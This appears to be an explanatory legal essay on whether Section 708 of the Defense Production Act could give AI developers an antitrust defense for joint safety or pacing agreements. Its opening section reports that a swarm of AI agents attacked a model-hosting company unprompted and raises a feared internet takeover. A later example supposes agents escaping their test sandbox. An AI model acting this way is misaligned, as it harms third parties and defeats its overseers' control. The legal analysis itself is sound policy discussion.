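# Section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a source of antitrust protection for AI safety agreements

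## Why AI developers want antitrust protection and what the Defense Production Act is

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the federal government bring competing companies together in a "voluntary agreement" to help provide for the national defense. A company that follows such an agreement has a defense if it is later sued under the antitrust laws, which forbid rivals to combine against their customers. Congress passed the Act in 1950, and federal agencies have used the section for oil, shipping, medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions. In September 2026, the head of an AI developer asked the federal government to allow talks with other developers about slowing down, which made it a practical question whether the section could also cover agreements among them.

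### The request of September 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On September 12, 2026, he called on AI companies to improve their systems more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet. By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training stops.

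Amodei's plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The remaining part, which Amodei calls democratic coordination, raises the antitrust problem. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He conceded that some of this is "legally challenging, and will require government support".

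*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as one for an antitrust waiver that would allow competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) also interprets the passage as a call for an exemption so that competitors can talk. Amodei's own wording, as quoted in a hostile column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), is a little softer. He says that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

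Accounts also differ on how much protection the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls the waiver "narrow." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, an October report that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, calls it "broad." The scope matters because a waiver that covered only talks between companies would leave them exposed to antitrust liability as soon as the talks produced an agreement.

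OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, confirmed that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver but said that the companies could work together on safety without waiting for one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because Lehane was talking about joint safety work, much of which is already lawful, while Amodei was talking about joint limits on pace, which may not be.

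A lawsuit followed within about a week. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the people allegedly harmed are those who pay for the products. It is far from clear that the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, but the suit shows that publicly asking for a waiver can be read as admitting that one is needed.

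### How antitrust law treats agreements among rivals

The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

Because Section 1 requires an agreement, a company may slow down by itself. Amodei announced in a follow-up post of November 30, 2026, reproduced in part in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic decided this alone, Section 1 doesn't apply. If it did so in exchange for a promise from OpenAI to do the same, Section 1 applies in full, even if the promise was unspoken. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, but the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v.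 Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must offer more than the fact that rivals behaved alike. This is a real obstacle for the four consumers, because executives don't promise one another anything merely by endorsing the same idea on the same day.

The word "unreasonably" comes from the courts. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Sherman Act as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Judges have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

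Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements among competitors as illegal without examining their effects. Price fixing is the standard example, but the rule also covers agreements to divide up customers or limit output. A defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that the fixed price was fair or that the motive was good.

Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The defendant can respond that the agreement also improved competition, for example by creating a product that no firm could have offered alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that the firms could have achieved the same benefit by less harmful means. These cases are slow and expensive, and defendants win most of them.

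Safety often does not count as a benefit in antitrust law, or not in the form AI developers would like to argue. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to submit competing bids, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that a defendant may not claim competition itself is the danger. Developers who say they slowed down because racing is dangerous are making nearly the same argument. They would do better to argue that joint standards yield a safer product that customers value more. That argument works well enough for a shared test of a model's safety, but it is hard to apply to an agreement that nobody will build a better model this year.

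There is also some precedent for treating slower innovation as an antitrust harm. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls. The defendants settled, so no court ruled on the merits. The case is also roughly the reverse of what Amodei has in mind, because the carmakers were accused of delaying a safety technology. Still, the government's theory was that rivals may not agree to slow the development of a technology, and on its face that theory applies to AI models too.

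Four kinds of parties could bring antitrust cases against a company that enters such an agreement. The Justice Department can bring civil suits and can prosecute clear per se violations, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents and enforce their states' own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs, including customers and competitors, can sue for injury to their business or property.

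Private plaintiffs are the most likely to worry a company's lawyers, because a plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages (three times the loss) plus attorney's fees. If a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost subscribers $100 million, the damages would be $300 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant, which would have no right under federal law to make the others pay their share.

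The Justice Department can promise not to sue AI developers over a safety agreement, but that promise would not stop state attorneys general or consumers from suing. Only a statute can protect developers against lawsuits from all of these parties.

### A shared flaw and a capped training run

Suppose that one developer discovers a trick that lets its agents escape their sealed test environment, and suspects that its rivals' agents could use the same trick. It warns the rivals, and each repairs the flaw in its own way and competes as hard as before on price, quality and speed. If someone sued, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the benefit to customers would be easy to see. The developer could still create antitrust risk by including release dates or prices in the warning, but it has no need to share them. Some doubt remains about closer cooperation on research. An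 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance confirming that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason.

Now suppose the same companies agree that for one year none of them will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so the cap limits how good a product each company can offer. It also relieves each company of the fear that a rival is about to release something better, and antitrust law is meant to preserve that competitive pressure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such arrangements, warns that opponents can characterize them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. According to Lawfare, a court that considered a coordinated pause a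 restriction of output would hold it illegal per se.

A court might judge a compute cap under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. A cap restricts an input to research and does not directly limit how many subscriptions a company sells, and judges are wary of applying the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. Under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show that the agreement benefits competition, even though its purpose is to reduce competition for a while, and the engineers' case would count against them.

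Many real proposals fall between sharing news of a security flaw and agreeing to a compute cap. One, discussed in Lawfare, is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, and the antitrust risk depends on how firmly each commits the participants. A developer that decides for itself to pause after reading a rival's warning is in a position close to that of the company that received news of a security flaw, but a contract requiring it to pause whenever a rival's model fails is much closer to the compute cap.

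The antitrust problem would disappear if Congress imposed the limits itself, because a company that obeys a legal duty has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Amodei proposed steps in this direction in a November post. According to Common Dreams, his proposals include mandatory risk assessments, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But Congress would have to pass such a law first, while the Defense Production Act is already law.

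### The Defense Production Act of 1950

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, so that the President could turn private industry to military production without new legislation each time. How the Act has developed since is somewhat disputed. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes it as a wartime measure that has grown into a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy, which administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries.

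The original Act had seven titles, three of which survive. Congress let the other four lapse in 1953, along with the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict credit.

Title I lets the President require a company to accept government orders needed for the national defense and to fill them ahead of its other business. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. This power to compel is what most people think of when they hear that a President has "invoked" the Act, and it is what the Pentagon has threatened to use against Anthropic. Title III lets the government expand the supply of things it considers essential through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments. Title VII, the general provisions, includes the Act's definitions, the government's power to collect information from industry, and the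 review of foreign investments on national security grounds.

Section 708 also belongs to Title VII. It works differently from Title I, since no company has to join a voluntary agreement and the government does not have to buy anything. Its stated purpose is for companies to make "voluntary agreements and plans of action to help provide for the national defense". President Trump relied on that language in June 2026, when he authorized the Secretary of Defense to use the section for munitions, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. Here, a plan of action is a documented method for carrying out an existing agreement.

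Section 708's reach therefore depends on what "national defense" means. The full definition, in section 702 of the Act, covers production and construction for military and energy purposes, aid to other countries for their armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling and space, along with "any directly related activity". It also includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and emergency preparedness activities under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law.

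The Act's definition of "national defense" does not name artificial intelligence, but it also does not name other things the Act has covered, such as hospital masks. Congress has widened the definition in stages, adding critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Grabow considers this expansion the main thing that has gone wrong with the Act. His complaint is mainly about subsidies, and it has less force against Section 708, which costs the Treasury little. The argument that a safety agreement among software companies provides for the national defense depends on this broad definition.

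### Which parts expire

Most of the Act is temporary and lapses unless Congress renews it. Section 717 sets an end date for Titles I, III and VII, but exempts four sections that Congress made permanent. Section 104 stops the President from using Title I to control wages or prices without authorization from Congress. Section 707 protects a company from liability when filling a priority order for the government forces it to let down another customer. The other two are section 721, on foreign investment, and Section 708, so the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, describes the Act's antitrust protections as permanent.

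The temporary parts of the Act were due to end on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, extended them. The bill was originally about trade with Africa, but the Senate replaced its entire text, as the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of August 2, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the date in section 717 to December 11, 2026. The President signed the bill on September 2. The White House's announcement, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), mentions extended authorities only in general terms, but a trade association's summary, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, lists the Defense Production Act among the laws the bill extends. Extending the temporary parts beyond December 11 would require another act of Congress.

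A lapse would leave Section 708 in force but remove some of the provisions that support it. The President's power to compel priority for government orders would end, as would the funding authorities of Title III. Section 702, which defines national defense, would also lapse because it is not among the four permanent sections. Read literally, the law would still give companies a defense against antitrust suits over agreements made for the national defense, but it would no longer define that term. A court would probably fall back on the old definition, but a company that could face treble damages might not want to rely on that.

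## How a voluntary agreement is made, approved and supervised

Section 708 protects a company only after federal officials have set up a particular agreement, which companies cannot do themselves. The officials must follow the procedure in subsections (c) to (n) of 50 U.S.C. 4558. A company that wants to use the antitrust defense must show that the government approved the agreement in accordance with Section 708 and that the company itself complied with the rules. A missed step could therefore defeat the defense, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for one.

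### From the presidential finding to the first meeting

Under subsection (c)(1), the President must find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" before he can consult companies about an agreement. The word "may" sets a low bar, since the threat does not need to have materialized.

The presidential finding can be very short. In his determination of June 11, 2026, on munitions, published in the Federal Register (2026), President Trump made the finding in one sentence and explained it in another, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and bottlenecks. The finding for nuclear fuel was less explicit. In *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Department of Energy argued that the President "effectively made such a finding" when he signed an executive order on the country's dependence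 on foreign uranium. That may be enough, but a company sued for treble damages could have to defend that argument in court. Sponsors of an AI agreement should therefore ask for an explicit finding like the one for munitions.

Subsection (c)(2)(A) allows the President to delegate his authority, but only to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the sponsor. It is not entirely clear whether the President may also delegate the finding. The text does not rule it out, but the government relied on the President's own finding for both munitions and nuclear fuel.

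The White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) already lets most departments sponsor agreements, because it gives that power to every agency head who holds other authority under the order. This includes the Secretary of Commerce, who has power over all materials, services and facilities that the order does not assign to another department. Commerce could therefore sponsor an AI agreement without a new delegation. Trump still made a new delegation for munitions to the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), which leaves less room to dispute the Secretary's authority.

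A sponsor also needs regulations on how agreements are made and carried out. Subsection (e)(1) requires these regulations and the Attorney General's approval of them, and under subsection (e)(2)(B) they cannot take effect until thirty days after publication. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) contains two relevant sets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the older set, 44 CFR Part 332, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981). The Energy Department wrote 10 CFR Part 821, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), for its nuclear fuel agreement. The two sets agree on most points of procedure.

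The sponsor must then consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before it consults any company (subsection (c)(2)(B)), and it needs the Attorney General's approval to consult companies at all (subsection (c)(2)(C)). Both sets of rules require a written proposal that states the agreement's purpose, the factual basis for the presidential finding, the intended participants and any coordination with other agencies. The Attorney General has delegated these functions to the head of the Antitrust Division, as the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) explains. The Antitrust Division would therefore decide whether developers may start discussing a compute cap under Section 708, and it is also the division that could prosecute them over one.

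Because clearance comes first, developers cannot safely draft a pacing agreement among themselves and then ask the government to approve it. Section 708 covers drafting talks only if the government has initiated the agreement.

A faster route exists for emergencies, though it saves little time. Under subsection (c)(3), the President can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The sponsor may then skip the ten-day consultation, and the President publishes the rule and the meeting notice as soon as practicable. The sponsor still needs the Attorney General's approval and, later, the necessity finding. An agreement meant to prevent a first attack by AI agents would not qualify, because the exception applies only after the damage has occurred.

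### Drafting, approval and entry into force

The sponsor or a delegate chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman must each attend or send someone (subsection (e)(3)(A)). At least seven days before a meeting, the sponsor publishes its time, place and nature in the Federal Register. Any interested person may submit written views and, unless the sponsor closes the meeting, attend and listen. That would include the four consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact. A verbatim transcript goes to the Attorney General and the FTC, and the finished agreement goes to both and to Congress.

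The participants must also be "reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment" (subsection (h)(10)). An agreement among the three or four largest developers might not meet this condition. They would probably argue that frontier development is its own segment, which is plausible, but a smaller company that wanted a say in the agreement could disagree.

Two written approvals bring the agreement into force. First, the sponsor approves the text, certifies that it is necessary for the purposes of subsection (c)(1), and submits a copy to Congress, which does not vote on it (subsection (f)(1)(A)). Second, after consulting the FTC chairman, the Attorney General must find that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement that does less harm to competition, or without any agreement, and must publish that finding in the Federal Register (subsection (f)(1)(B)).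 For a pacing agreement, the Attorney General would have to conclude that nothing less harmful to competition than a joint limit could reasonably achieve the purpose.

The Justice Department's published findings explain little about how it reaches them. Its April 2026 notice on the revised nuclear fuel agreement describes the planned consortium, restates the legal test, and reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, found the test met. The notice does not discuss any less restrictive alternatives, and an outsider cannot tell from it how thorough the review was.

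An agreement may take effect once the notice is published. It expires five years later, but can be extended for another five years if, immediately before the expiry date, the sponsor repeats the certification, the Attorney General repeats the finding, and they publish both (subsection (f)(2)). Until 2009 the term was two years.

| Step | Who acts | Document | Time limit in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
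| Presidential finding, (c)(1) | President | Finding of a possible direct threat | None |
| Delegation, (c)(2)(A) | President | Memorandum or standing executive order | None |
| Rules, (e)(1)–(2) | Sponsor, with the Attorney General's approval | Regulations in the Federal Register | Publication at least 30 days before they take effect |
| Clearance to consult industry, (c)(2)(B)–(C) | Attorney General, after consulting the FTC | Sponsor's written proposal, under the rules | Sponsor consults both at least 10 days before consulting industry |
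| Drafting meetings, (e)(3) | Sponsor chairs; Attorney General and FTC chairman or their delegates attend | Public notice, verbatim transcript, draft agreement | Notice at least 7 days before each meeting |
| Approval, (f)(1)(A) | Sponsor | Written certification, with a copy of the agreement to Congress | None |
| Necessity finding, (f)(1)(B) | Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman | Written finding in the Federal Register | None |
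| Expiry or renewal, (f)(2) | Sponsor and Attorney General | New certification and new finding | 5 years after entry into force |

These waiting periods come to seventeen days, or forty-seven if the sponsor has to write rules first. The longer delays come from the steps taken by the President, the sponsor and the Attorney General, none of whom has a deadline. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial base policy chief, started work on a munitions agreement when he arrived in September 2025. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) reports that he told an audience in June 2026 that "it's taken us nine months to make this work". By then the Pentagon had only completed the first two steps, the presidential finding and the delegation.

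Other agencies have moved faster. For nuclear fuel, the President signed his order in May 2025, and the Energy Department's rules took effect on September 24. The first necessity finding, in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, came before the end of that year. During the pandemic, Trump delegated his authority on March 27, 2020, and FEMA published a draft agreement on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). An AI safety agreement could well be ready within Amodei's six to twelve months if it moved at the pandemic's pace, but at the munitions pace the developers might not have held their first drafting meeting by then.

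### Agreements and plans of action

A voluntary agreement can be general, because the participants can leave the details to plans of action (subsection (b)(2)). Developers might agree, for example, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. A plan of action would then name the tests, who runs them and the result at which a developer must stop. This detail is useful because the antitrust defense covers an action taken to carry out an agreement only if the action falls within the scope of the agreement or of an approved plan.

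The sponsor and the Attorney General must also approve plans of action. Each plan needs its own certification, a copy sent to Congress and a published finding of necessity, and has its own five-year term. In April 2026 the Justice Department published one notice for the revised nuclear fuel agreement and a separate notice in the Federal Register (2026) for its three plans of action. Each plan had its own committee: one for mining, milling, conversion and enrichment; one for fabrication, recycling and reactors; and one for workforce, supply chains and finance. The Antitrust Division reviewed all three plans together, so an agreement with several plans may not need a separate review for each.

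Participants could therefore start with a modest agreement and add plans of action as they learned what worked. But a plan only implements an agreement, so developers who had agreed only to share test results could not use one to cap each other's compute. They would need a new or modified agreement, and the Attorney General would have to assess a much greater harm to competition.

### Meetings and records

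Under both sets of rules, the sponsor must call or approve in advance every meeting at which participants in an approved agreement discuss problems, set policies or make decisions. The statute specifies who chairs the drafting meetings but not who chairs these. A federal employee must attend every meeting (subsection (h)(5)). Temporary experts and consultants do not count, which makes it harder for an agency to bring in someone from industry as the monitor. The Attorney General, the FTC chairman and the sponsor may all attend or send delegates, and all three must receive notice beforehand. Congress must also receive written notice (subsection (h)(11)).

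Under both sets of rules, a single participant may meet the sponsor alone to deliver or exchange information without these formalities, provided that the Attorney General and the FTC chairman promptly receive a copy. This exception would be useful for AI safety because a developer that discovered a dangerous capability could tell the sponsor the same day. The developer would still need the sponsor's approval and a federal employee present to meet with its rivals about what to do.

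Meetings where companies draft or carry out an agreement are open to any interested person by default. The sponsor can close a meeting if the discussion would fall under an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, which governs public access to agency meetings (section 552b(c) of title 5). The exemptions include classified matters, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Drafting meetings need seven days' public notice even if they are closed. For a meeting to carry out an agreement, the sponsor must publish a notice in advance if the meeting is open. If it is closed, the sponsor must publish the notice within ten days of the meeting, which can mean afterward (subsection (h)(8)).

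The government must keep a full transcript of each drafting meeting. Once the agreement is in force, the companies do most of the record-keeping. They must keep minutes, transcripts, documents and other data for five years, including communications "among themselves or with any other member of their industry" that relate to carrying out the agreement. For example, they would have to keep an email in which an engineer at one developer asks an engineer at another how the compute cap applies to a training run. The companies must promise in writing to let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman inspect and copy these records on reasonable notice.

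Records that reach the government are also open to the public, but three exemptions taken from the Freedom of Information Act let officials withhold classified material, material that another statute exempts from disclosure, and trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Companies must mark the passages they want withheld and give their reasons. The exemptions do not include the usual one for an agency's internal deliberations, so officials cannot withhold a transcript merely because a frank discussion would embarrass the government.

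Anyone who thinks that officials have wrongly closed a meeting or withheld a record can sue under subsection (m) in the federal district court in Washington. The judge decides the question afresh and may read the documents in private, and the government must justify the secrecy.

These protections keep trade secrets from the public but not from the other participating companies, which may be the greater worry for a frontier developer. The agreement itself would have to limit what those companies see, for example by having developers send their test results to the sponsor, which could pass on only the conclusions.

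### The exemption from advisory committee law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now chapter 10 of title 5, governs outside groups that advise federal agencies. Such a group generally needs a charter, a balanced membership and public meetings. A group of AI executives meeting regularly with the Commerce Department might well count as an advisory committee, and a critic could then sue over its membership or closed meetings.

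Subsection (n) removes most of this risk. It exempts from advisory committee law the consultations in which the government and industry develop an agreement, as well as activities under an approved agreement or plan of action. Before 2009 the exemption covered only those activities, so the consultations had less protection.

The exemption has two limits. It covers activities under an approved agreement only if they comply with Section 708, so participants who ignore the section's rules on meetings and records could lose this exemption as well as their antitrust defense. A sponsor may also set up a formal advisory committee under subsection (d), which remains subject to the ordinary law except for the activities that subsection (n) exempts. The committee must have a federal employee as chair and include representatives of the public. A sponsor who wanted academics or civil society groups to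 have an established role in an AI agreement could use such a committee, but would have to follow more procedures.

### Monitoring, modification and termination

Subsection (g) directs the Attorney General and the FTC chairman to monitor every agreement. They check that each agreement serves its purpose, that participants keep to its terms and the rules, and that it does not harm competition more than necessary. The Attorney General (subsection (k)) and the sponsor (subsection (l)) each report to Congress and the President on the agreements at least once a year.

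The FTC describes its role as participating in "developing, implementing, monitoring, and reporting on" voluntary agreements. It has a right to be heard at nearly every stage. Its chairman or a delegate attends the drafting meetings and may attend later ones, and the chairman can inspect the records. But the FTC cannot block or end an agreement. If its chairman objected to a pacing agreement and the Attorney General did not, the agreement could go ahead.

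Either the Attorney General or the sponsor may terminate or modify an agreement in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman (subsection (h)(9)). The statute requires no particular reason and no notice period. Participants keep their protection for what they did before the termination, but immediately lose it for anything they do afterward. If the Attorney General ended a compute cap on Monday, a developer that still held back a training run on Tuesday because its rivals were doing the same would have no defense under Section 708. A company can also leave on its own by giving the sponsor written notice.

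It is less clear what protection remains after an agreement is modified. Read literally, subsection (h)(9) withdraws the antitrust protection for everything participants do after a modification, even if they follow the new terms. The Energy Department's rules repeat that wording. FEMA's rules remove protection only from acts "beyond the scope of the modified agreement", which makes far more sense, since otherwise even a small correction would end the agreement's protection. Until a court or Congress settles the question, cautious participants would ask for a new certification and necessity finding whenever the government makes a substantive change to an agreement.

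### Which rules would bind the Commerce Department

The main difference between the two sets of rules is who controls the sponsor. Under FEMA's rules, the sponsor works "subject to the direction and control" of FEMA's administrator, who must approve the sponsor's certification before it goes to the Attorney General. The sponsor also needs the administrator's consent to modify or terminate an agreement, and the administrator can order it to do either. The Energy Department left FEMA out of its rules and deals directly with the Attorney General.

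FEMA's rules are also older than important parts of the statute, and don't mention plans of action, which Congress added in 1991. They allow a sponsor to close a meeting only on the three grounds for withholding records, while the Energy Department may use the whole Sunshine Act list. That list includes information whose early release would seriously frustrate a proposed agency action, a ground that could help a sponsor close a meeting about an unrepaired flaw in several companies' models.

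FEMA's rules still describe the purpose of voluntary agreements as expanding production "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand", a phrase that Congress struck from Section 708 in 2009 in favor of helping to provide for the national defense. The difference matters for AI because a pacing agreement does not expand production. A regulation cannot narrow the statute it implements, so the old phrase should not prevent such an agreement from qualifying, but a plaintiff would certainly quote it. The Energy Department's rules refer to expanding supply "beyond levels needed to help provide for the national defense", which appears to combine the old and new language.

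If the Commerce Department sponsored an AI agreement today, it would have to follow FEMA's rules, including those that give FEMA control over the sponsor. FEMA's rules are written to cover "all voluntary agreements", and Commerce was among the departments that concurred in them in 1981. The Energy Department's rules would not apply, because they cover only agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies. There is some doubt about how FEMA's rules bind another department, since Executive Order 13603 provides that other agencies "may" adopt Homeland Security's rules. Commerce could remove the doubt by formally adopting them.

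Commerce could also write its own rules, as the Energy Department did. Energy cited the same executive order as its authority, but that is a generous reading, because the provision is about adopting another department's rules. Subsection (e)(1) is a firmer basis, because it says that officials who hold the President's delegated power must issue rules. Commerce would need the Attorney General's approval, but its rules could then remove FEMA's control, cover plans of action and use the wider grounds for closing meetings.

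The new rules might not take long. Energy published its rules without proposing them for comment, and accepted comments during the thirty days before they took effect. It relied on section 709 of the Act, which lets an agency issue temporary rules this way if urgent circumstances make the normal process impracticable. But section 709 is itself temporary under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, and could lapse on December 11 with the Act's other temporary parts. If it did, Commerce would probably have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before issuing a final one, or use FEMA's 1981 rules instead.

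## What the antitrust defense covers and where it stops

Section 708 gives companies that complete this procedure a defense they have to raise and prove in court, not an immunity that could end a lawsuit at the outset. A company might not be able to prove the defense until after the plaintiffs have searched its emails and questioned its executives. A judge could dismiss the case sooner if the complaint and the public record already established every element of the defense, but they rarely establish some elements, such as the company's own compliance with the rules.

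Under subsection (a), the only protection the Defense Production Act gives anyone from the antitrust laws is the defense in subsection (j). An official's encouragement doesn't help a company that cannot meet the defense's terms. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* divides the defense into four paragraphs.

### What a defendant has to prove

"Any person" can raise the defense in a civil or criminal case under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State". The Act defines the antitrust laws to include the Sherman Act and the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition. The defense therefore works against both government agencies and private plaintiffs.

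What a company must prove depends on whether it was drafting the agreement or carrying it out. During drafting, it must show that it acted "in the course of developing" an agreement that the President initiated, in practice through the sponsor. It doesn't have to show that its action fell within the terms of an approved agreement, because none exists yet. Developers could therefore discuss a compute cap at a drafting meeting, and the discussion should stay protected even if the Attorney General later refused to approve the cap.

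There is some doubt about whether the defense covers meetings to draft an agreement, because paragraph (1) also requires a defendant to have acted in accordance with the agreement's terms, which nobody can do before the terms exist. A court would presumably ignore that condition for drafting meetings. But a developer that delayed a training run because the draft contained a cap would be carrying out an agreement that nobody had approved, and it would have no defense.

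Once an agreement is in force, a company raising the defense must show that officials approved the agreement in accordance with Section 708, and that its action was "specified in, or was within the scope of" the agreement or an approved plan of action. For example, if an agreement required developers to stop work on any model that failed a certain test, a properly arranged meeting to decide how to score the test would be within its scope, but a deal to raise subscription prices during the pause would not, even if the companies made it at the same meeting.

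The company must also have complied with Section 708 and its regulations, and kept to the terms of the agreement. These conditions apply to "such person", meaning the company that raises the defense. If one developer skipped its record-keeping, it could lose its defense while the others kept theirs. It might then have to pay treble damages for the whole slowdown alone.

A mistake by the government is more dangerous, because every participant can lose the defense at once. Under paragraph (2), the defense is unavailable unless the President or his designee "has authorized and actively supervised" the agreement or plan. The Act doesn't define active supervision, but courts use the phrase in another part of antitrust law, which protects private companies that restrain competition under a state's regulatory program. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court held that state officials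 must actually use their power to review what the companies do, not just have it.

If a court applied that standard here, having a federal employee sit silently through the meetings might not be enough. The sponsor would have to examine the substance of the decisions, such as whether a failed test justified a pause. It would need staff who understand the tests, and participants would be wise to ask for written evidence of each review.

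Paragraph (3) puts the burden of proving all these elements on the defendant. It doesn't specify how convincing the proof must be, but civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not.

### Acts meant to violate antitrust law

Even a company that proves every element of the defense loses it if the plaintiff or prosecutor shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws" (paragraph (4)). The Congressional Research Service lists the absence of such a purpose among the things companies must show, but that is hard to reconcile with the text, which puts the burden on the other side. The difference matters in practice because a company would find it hard to prove that its executives had no such purpose.

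The defense has an exception for actions taken for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws, but it is unclear what counts as such a purpose. Developers who agree to a compute cap know that it restricts competition, which is why they want a defense. If that knowledge were enough to trigger the exception, the defense would protect almost nothing. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020), a client alert from the law firm White & Case, suggests that the exception covers only actions that companies take solely to violate antitrust law and that go beyond the approved agreement.

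The word "solely" does not appear in the statute, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on it heavily. A court could instead ask what the main purpose was. Suppose an executive supports a safety cap and emails a colleague that it will also stop a smaller rival from catching up. The plaintiffs would show the jury that email. The company would answer that it wanted an advantage and believed it was getting one lawfully. That is probably the better argument, but companies would want to avoid having to make it.

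### The defense to breach-of-contract claims

A company that follows a voluntary agreement may have to break its contracts with others. For example, a developer might have promised a large customer a new model by June but be unable to finish the training run because of the agreement's compute cap. If the customer sues for breach of contract in federal or state court, subsection (o) gives the developer a defense separate from the antitrust defense.

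The contract defense is narrower than the antitrust defense. It applies only if the breach was "caused predominantly" by action to carry out an approved agreement or plan, so a developer that would have missed the June deadline anyway can't use it. It doesn't cover action taken to draft the agreement or plan. The company must also have acted "during an emergency", a term that Section 708 doesn't define. And it must still do what it can to limit the customer's loss, perhaps by offering its best existing model in the meantime.

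The emergency condition could cause trouble for AI developers. The President has to find only that conditions may pose a threat, and so could properly start an agreement well before a judge would say there was an emergency. Developers who sign long-term contracts with customers or suppliers of computing power should therefore include an exception for voluntary agreements. Section 707 would not protect them, because it covers companies that obey government orders, and a voluntary agreement isn't an order.

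### From immunity to a defense

The protection was much broader in 1950, when the original Section 708 gave companies immunity for any "act or omission to act" that the President requested under a voluntary agreement or program. According to Toto and colleagues, the government approved 30 agreements within a year of the Act's passage, including agreements among makers of tanks, artillery shells and trucks.

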